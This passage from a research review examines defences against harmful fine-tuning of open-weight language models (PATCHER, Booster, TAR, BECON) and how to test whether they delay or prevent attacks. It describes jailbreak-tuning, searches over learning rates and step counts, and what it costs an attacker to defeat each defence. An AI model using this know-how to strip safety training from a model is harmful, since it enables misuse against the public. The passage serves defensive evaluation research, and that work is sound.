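| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% | 22% |
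| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% | 27% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% | 26% |

PATCHER did better on average with every judge, but by 3 to 6 points instead of 30. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the rates on HEx-PHI were almost the same, at 17.0% after ordinary training and 16.2% with PATCHER. The gap shrank mostly because the ordinary model's rate was less than half as high under the other judges.

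A human check doesn't settle which judge is right. One student labelled 650 answers and marked 137 as harmful, close to Qwen3-Max's total of 139, but only 108 answers were marked as harmful by both. The published figures don't break the disagreements down by defence, so Qwen3-Max may have overstated the harm for one defence and understated it for another. Lowering Qwen3-Max's threshold from five to four left PATCHER well ahead, at 36.7% compared with 63.8%, but that test used the same judge.

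### What the longer simulation costs

Simulating one step per update was not the cheap option in this comparison:

| Defence | Training time | Total GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 hours | 35 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.33 hours | 36 GB |
| PATCHER, parallel version | 1.55 hours | 91 GB |
| PATCHER | 2.25 hours | 44 GB |
| TAR | 2.50 hours | 71 GB |
| Booster | 3.32 hours | 54 GB |

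Most of the difference in training time between PATCHER and Booster comes from the number of gradient evaluations. Booster needs three for each of its 15,000 updates, or 45,000 in total. PATCHER needs two per update, one at w and one at w + δ, plus 4,500 for the simulated attacks, or 34,500 in total. That is 2.3 times as many as ordinary training needs, which is close to the measured ratio of training times. Each of PATCHER's simulated attacks is 300 times as long as Booster's, but PATCHER simulates fewer harmful steps overall.

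The parallel version runs the attack and the defence on separate GPUs, so the defence uses displacements from a slightly older model. This version protected similarly well on AdvBench (19.0%) but less well on BeaverTails (26.1%, compared with 18.1%).

These figures also suggest that compute isn't the main obstacle to simulating the full attack. Raising PATCHER's simulation from 300 to 2,000 steps would require about 60,000 gradient evaluations in total and perhaps four hours of training. The stronger reason to stop at 300 is that the benefit had begun to level off.

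### Steps, loss, data and optimiser

Zloczower and colleagues argue that a defender can't win by training for longer, because the attacker sees the released weights and then chooses a training budget. This is a good argument against promising permanent protection, but longer simulations can still be useful. TAR's 64 simulated steps gave a plateau of about 500 real steps, and PATCHER's 300 simulated steps gave some protection after 2,000 real ones. A defence can therefore last for several times more steps than it simulated, at least when the real attack resembles the simulated one.

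Even a short attack can succeed if it differs from the simulated ones. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, TAR resisted the attack at the lowest learning rate, but when the rate was ten times higher, an attacker restored the hazardous knowledge in about 66 steps. TAR simulates almost that many steps, so too short a horizon can't explain the failure.

Simulating a different kind of attack can help when simulating more steps would not. Early versions of TAR failed against an attack that fine-tuned the model first on ordinary text and then on hazardous biology. When *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulations, the model's accuracy on hazardous questions after a 500-step version of the attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Average accuracy across all the attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The simulations were no longer than before, but they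 now included a data schedule that TAR had not trained against.

Too few simulated steps can explain why PATCHER fails at 50 steps and works better at 300, and why TAR's plateau grows as it simulates more steps. The number of steps doesn't account for why 64 simulated steps worked with an entropy loss but not with MLAC's loss, or why RMSProp and a preference loss weakened PATCHER. For a defence that already simulates several hundred steps, varying the simulated attacker's data, loss and optimiser looks more promising than adding steps, though nobody has yet tested this on PATCHER.

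## How can a test tell delay from prevention?

A test can separate delay from prevention only if it measures the model at several points in a long attack and puts an undefended model through the same attack. Suppose a defence makes every attack need four times as many steps. The undefended model gives harmful answers to 40% of test prompts after 1,000 steps and 75% after 2,000. The defended model reaches the same rates after 4,000 and 8,000 steps. Someone who stops the attack at 2,000 steps finds 75% without the defence and 5% with it, and may well conclude that the defence blocks the attack. Someone who stops at 8,000 finds 75% in both cases and may conclude that the defence does nothing. Both measurements are correct, but neither shows that the defence makes the attack take four times as many steps.

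A more useful quantity is T(φ), the number of steps an attack needs to reach a harmfulness of φ. The delay is then

delay(φ) = T(φ) with the defence / T(φ) without it

A defence prevents the attack if T(φ) is infinite, but no experiment can observe that. If harmfulness is still below φ when a run ends after 2,000 steps, the tester knows only that T(φ) is more than 2,000. Similarly, a medical trial gives only a minimum survival time for patients who are still alive when it ends.

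### Doubling the attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simple check for attacks on classifiers. The tester plots the attack's success against its number of iterations, then doubles the iterations and verifies that success does not rise. If it does, the attack had not finished, and the classifier is less robust than it first appeared. Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* advises running at least 1,000 iterations, because shorter attacks take more care to get right.

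The check was designed to show whether the attack is strong enough. The success of a bounded image attack eventually levels off, and that level measures how well the defence works. Fine-tuning has no such bound, so its success may level off only temporarily. In the invented example, the defence passes because doubling the attack from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raises the defended model's harmful rate by less than half a percentage point, but doubling again to 4,000 steps raises it by 35 points.

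The undefended model is a better guide to how long the attack should run. If its harmfulness levels off after 2,000 steps, ruling out a tenfold delay takes an attack of about 20,000 steps. The longer attack also needs its own learning-rate schedule. If the rate has fallen almost to zero before the extra steps begin, they will barely change the weights, and a defence could pass for that reason alone.

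Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. For a one-step defence, a small drop in harmful loss after the simulated step shows only that training worked. They add that an attack outside the conditions a defence claims to cover can be useful research but doesn't break the defence. By that standard, a successful 20,000-step attack refutes an unqualified claim that a model resists harmful fine-tuning, but not a claim of protection for 2,000 steps, so developers have good reason to state an attack budget.

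### The immunization criteria

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions for a successful defence:

- **Resistance:** harmful training does not push the model's harmfulness above a threshold φ that the defender chooses.
- **Stability:** the defended model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original, and is no easier to misuse in other ways.
- **Generalisation:** resistance holds for harmful data the defender did not use. The new data may come from the same domain or, in a harder test, from another one, such as harmful questions and answers after a defence trained on toxic text.
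- **Trainability:** the model learns harmless tasks in about as many steps as before.

Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune would still be safe from attackers. The paper includes it because people who want to train the model for ordinary purposes would otherwise have a reason to undo the defence.

Strong resistance requires the model's harmfulness after t attack steps, f(wₜ), to stay at or below a threshold φ for every t. Weak resistance requires this only for the first T steps, and the defender tries to make T larger than the number of steps the attacker has the resources to run. Experiments can support a claim of weak resistance, but strong resistance needs a proof or a mechanism such as cryptographic authorisation for changing the weights.

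When a model's weights are open, even strong resistance depends on the paper's assumption that the attacker can't afford to train a new model from scratch. "Prevention" can therefore only mean making the attack cost about as much as training from scratch.

The choice of the harmfulness threshold φ matters as much as the budget. The strict option sets φ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A more lenient option requires only that the defended model be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, which the paper does not regard as an actual defence. Booster easily meets the lenient threshold in its own standard test.

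To measure resistance, the paper recommends large datasets, many epochs and learning rates ranging from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it. It also recommends that developers design attacks that exploit knowledge of their own defence.

### Searching for the strongest attack

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests such defences against a common set of nine attacks. Six train the model on harmful data, two train it on harmless text from books, and one leaves the weights unchanged but alters the model's internal representation of the prompt. For each of the eight training attacks, a search program tries 40 combinations of settings on every model. The learning rate ranges from 0.000001 to 0.001, and the maximum number of steps from 16 to 1,024.

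A judge scores the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. The reported result is the highest score among the attempts that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, the search can select a model that complies with every request but is of little use. In one case, full-parameter fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

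All 21 models in the main comparison reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak prompt (text meant to bypass refusals) to the harmful training examples. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, only slightly more than ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights (0.82) or of low-rank adapters (0.81).

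Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The 10% limit does not correct for this, because it is measured from each model's own starting point. Low capability can also look like resistance in an undefended model. After the attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were worse.

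Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, mostly with the original papers' settings. On two of the models, Booster's average score under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Targeted Vaccine left the two Llama models with MMLU-Pro accuracy below 10%, and attacks still raised their average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

Many of these defences were designed for milder attacks, so the team also tested Booster and a variant of TAR that simulates one attack step instead of the original's 64. The weaker test was a LoRA attack of at most 64 steps in batches of 16, with 2% harmful data, or about 20 harmful examples. Tuning the defences against this attack helped. Booster's score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only to 0.41 on the base Llama-3-8B, and the TAR variant's fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength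 LoRA attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82. Someone who ran only the weak attack could have reported that Booster almost completely protected Qwen3-8B. The strong attack used both more harmful data and more steps, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

A larger dataset made attacks somewhat stronger even without a defence. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best of 70 attempts scored about 0.63 with 64 harmful examples and about 0.70 with 3,000, at similar levels of capability. Allowing two other optimisers besides AdamW made no difference. If an undefended model's score levels off with a small dataset, a larger one may therefore still raise it.

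The benchmark is better at ruling out prevention than at measuring delay. Its main scores record the most harmful acceptable result, whether the attack took 16 steps or 1,024, so a defence that raised the number of steps needed from 50 to 1,000 could appear to do nothing. Even that delay would fall well short of many published claims. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which Casper and colleagues report that defence papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

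### Is delay worth having?

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) sets out to delay an attacker who has a certain training budget. Its method, BECON, penalises the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step, much as Booster does, and gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. It also tries to increase the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the harmful loss.

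Their theory covers plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, which a language model's loss is not. For all but the smallest usable learning rates, it says that the fraction of the initial excess harmful loss remaining after t steps is at least

(1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ

minus a term that depends on the gradients along the way. This guarantee shrinks towards zero as t grows, whatever the value of κ. Even if the subtracted term were zero, guaranteeing that half the excess remained after 10,000 steps would take a κ of about 43,000. The theory supports weak resistance, then, and a defender who wants twice the guaranteed delay needs about twice the condition number.

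Delay is easiest to justify as a goal in a fine-tuning service, where the provider can cap the number of steps. A one-step defence then only has to hold for that many steps, at the highest learning rate the service allows and with the worst data that gets past its filters. If customers can fine-tune the same model again, the cap must apply to the total steps across all their jobs. A longer attack also gives the provider more data to inspect and more time to intervene.

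Booster's own results give a rough estimate of how many fine-tuning steps a provider could allow. If the provider tolerates an attack success rate of 10%, and a tenth of the upload is harmful and the rest is SST2, interpolation gives a limit of about 2,100 steps with Booster and below 1,000 without it. Booster did worse than ordinary safety training in later tests with general instructions, which suggests that the same limit could be unsafe for other customers.

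Someone who holds the weights can run as many fine-tuning steps as they can pay for, and each step costs little. If a suitable GPU costs $3 an hour, Huang and colleagues' six-minute standard attack costs 30 cents, and a defence that doubles the number of steps adds another 30 cents. A thousandfold delay would mean two million steps, which would take about 100 hours and cost $300. Zloczower and colleagues note that Carlini's group made a similar point about image attacks, where few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

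An attacker can also use computation to try different settings. Forty attempts of 1,024 steps each total about 41,000 steps, which would take roughly two hours at the same speed, not counting evaluation time. A one-step defence for open weights would have to hold for more than 41,000 steps to outlast one such search, and for millions of steps before the cost of computing became a serious obstacle. Huang and colleagues' longest attack on Booster lasted 7,000 steps.

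The best argument for a smaller delay is that, besides more money, an attacker may need more harmful examples, more skill or more patience, and some casual users will give up. This protection is fragile, though, because one person who succeeds can publish the modified weights, and everyone else can then use them without doing any training.

### A reporting table

A table like the one below would let readers judge the delay. It continues the example from the start of this section, and all its numbers are made up. Each row is a separate attack with its own learning-rate schedule, and each pair of percentages gives the defended model first and the undefended model second.

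| Steps | Learning rate | Weights updated | Displacement, defended model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 5% / 5% | 60% / 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | LoRA, rank 32 | 1.6 | 5% / 40% | 60% / 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.00001 | LoRA, rank 32 | 2.2 | 5% / 75% | 60% / 61% |
| 4,000 | 0.00001 | LoRA, rank 32 | 3.2 | 40% / 75% | 59% / 61% |
| 8,000 | 0.00001 | LoRA, rank 32 | 4.5 | 75% / 75% | 58% / 60% |
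| 2,000 | 0.00004 | LoRA, rank 32 | 8.9 | 75% / 76% | 58% / 60% |
| 2,000 | 0.00001 | All | 6.0 | 74% / 76% | 58% / 60% |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | LoRA, rank 32 | 220 | 8% / 9% | 26% / 25% |

The defended model reaches 40% after 4,000 steps and the undefended one after 1,000, a fourfold delay. But that delay applies only to low-rank attacks at the lowest learning rate. With a learning rate four times higher, or with all the weights updated, 2,000 steps are enough to defeat the defence. In the last row, harmfulness is low because training has ruined the model. The same training also ruins the undefended model, so the low harmfulness is not due to the defence.

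The displacement column helps explain the failures. The defence holds in runs that end within 2.2 of the released weights and, apart from the ruined model, fails in runs that end 3.2 or more away. In a real evaluation, this pattern would be evidence that the defence protects only a region around the released weights. To compare low-rank and full updates, the tester has to merge each adapter into the model before measuring the distance.

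Each harmfulness figure should also come with the worst result from several random seeds, since Qi and colleagues found that testing only one seed can miss a successful attack. It should also name the judge used, because PATCHER's advantage shrank sharply under other judges.
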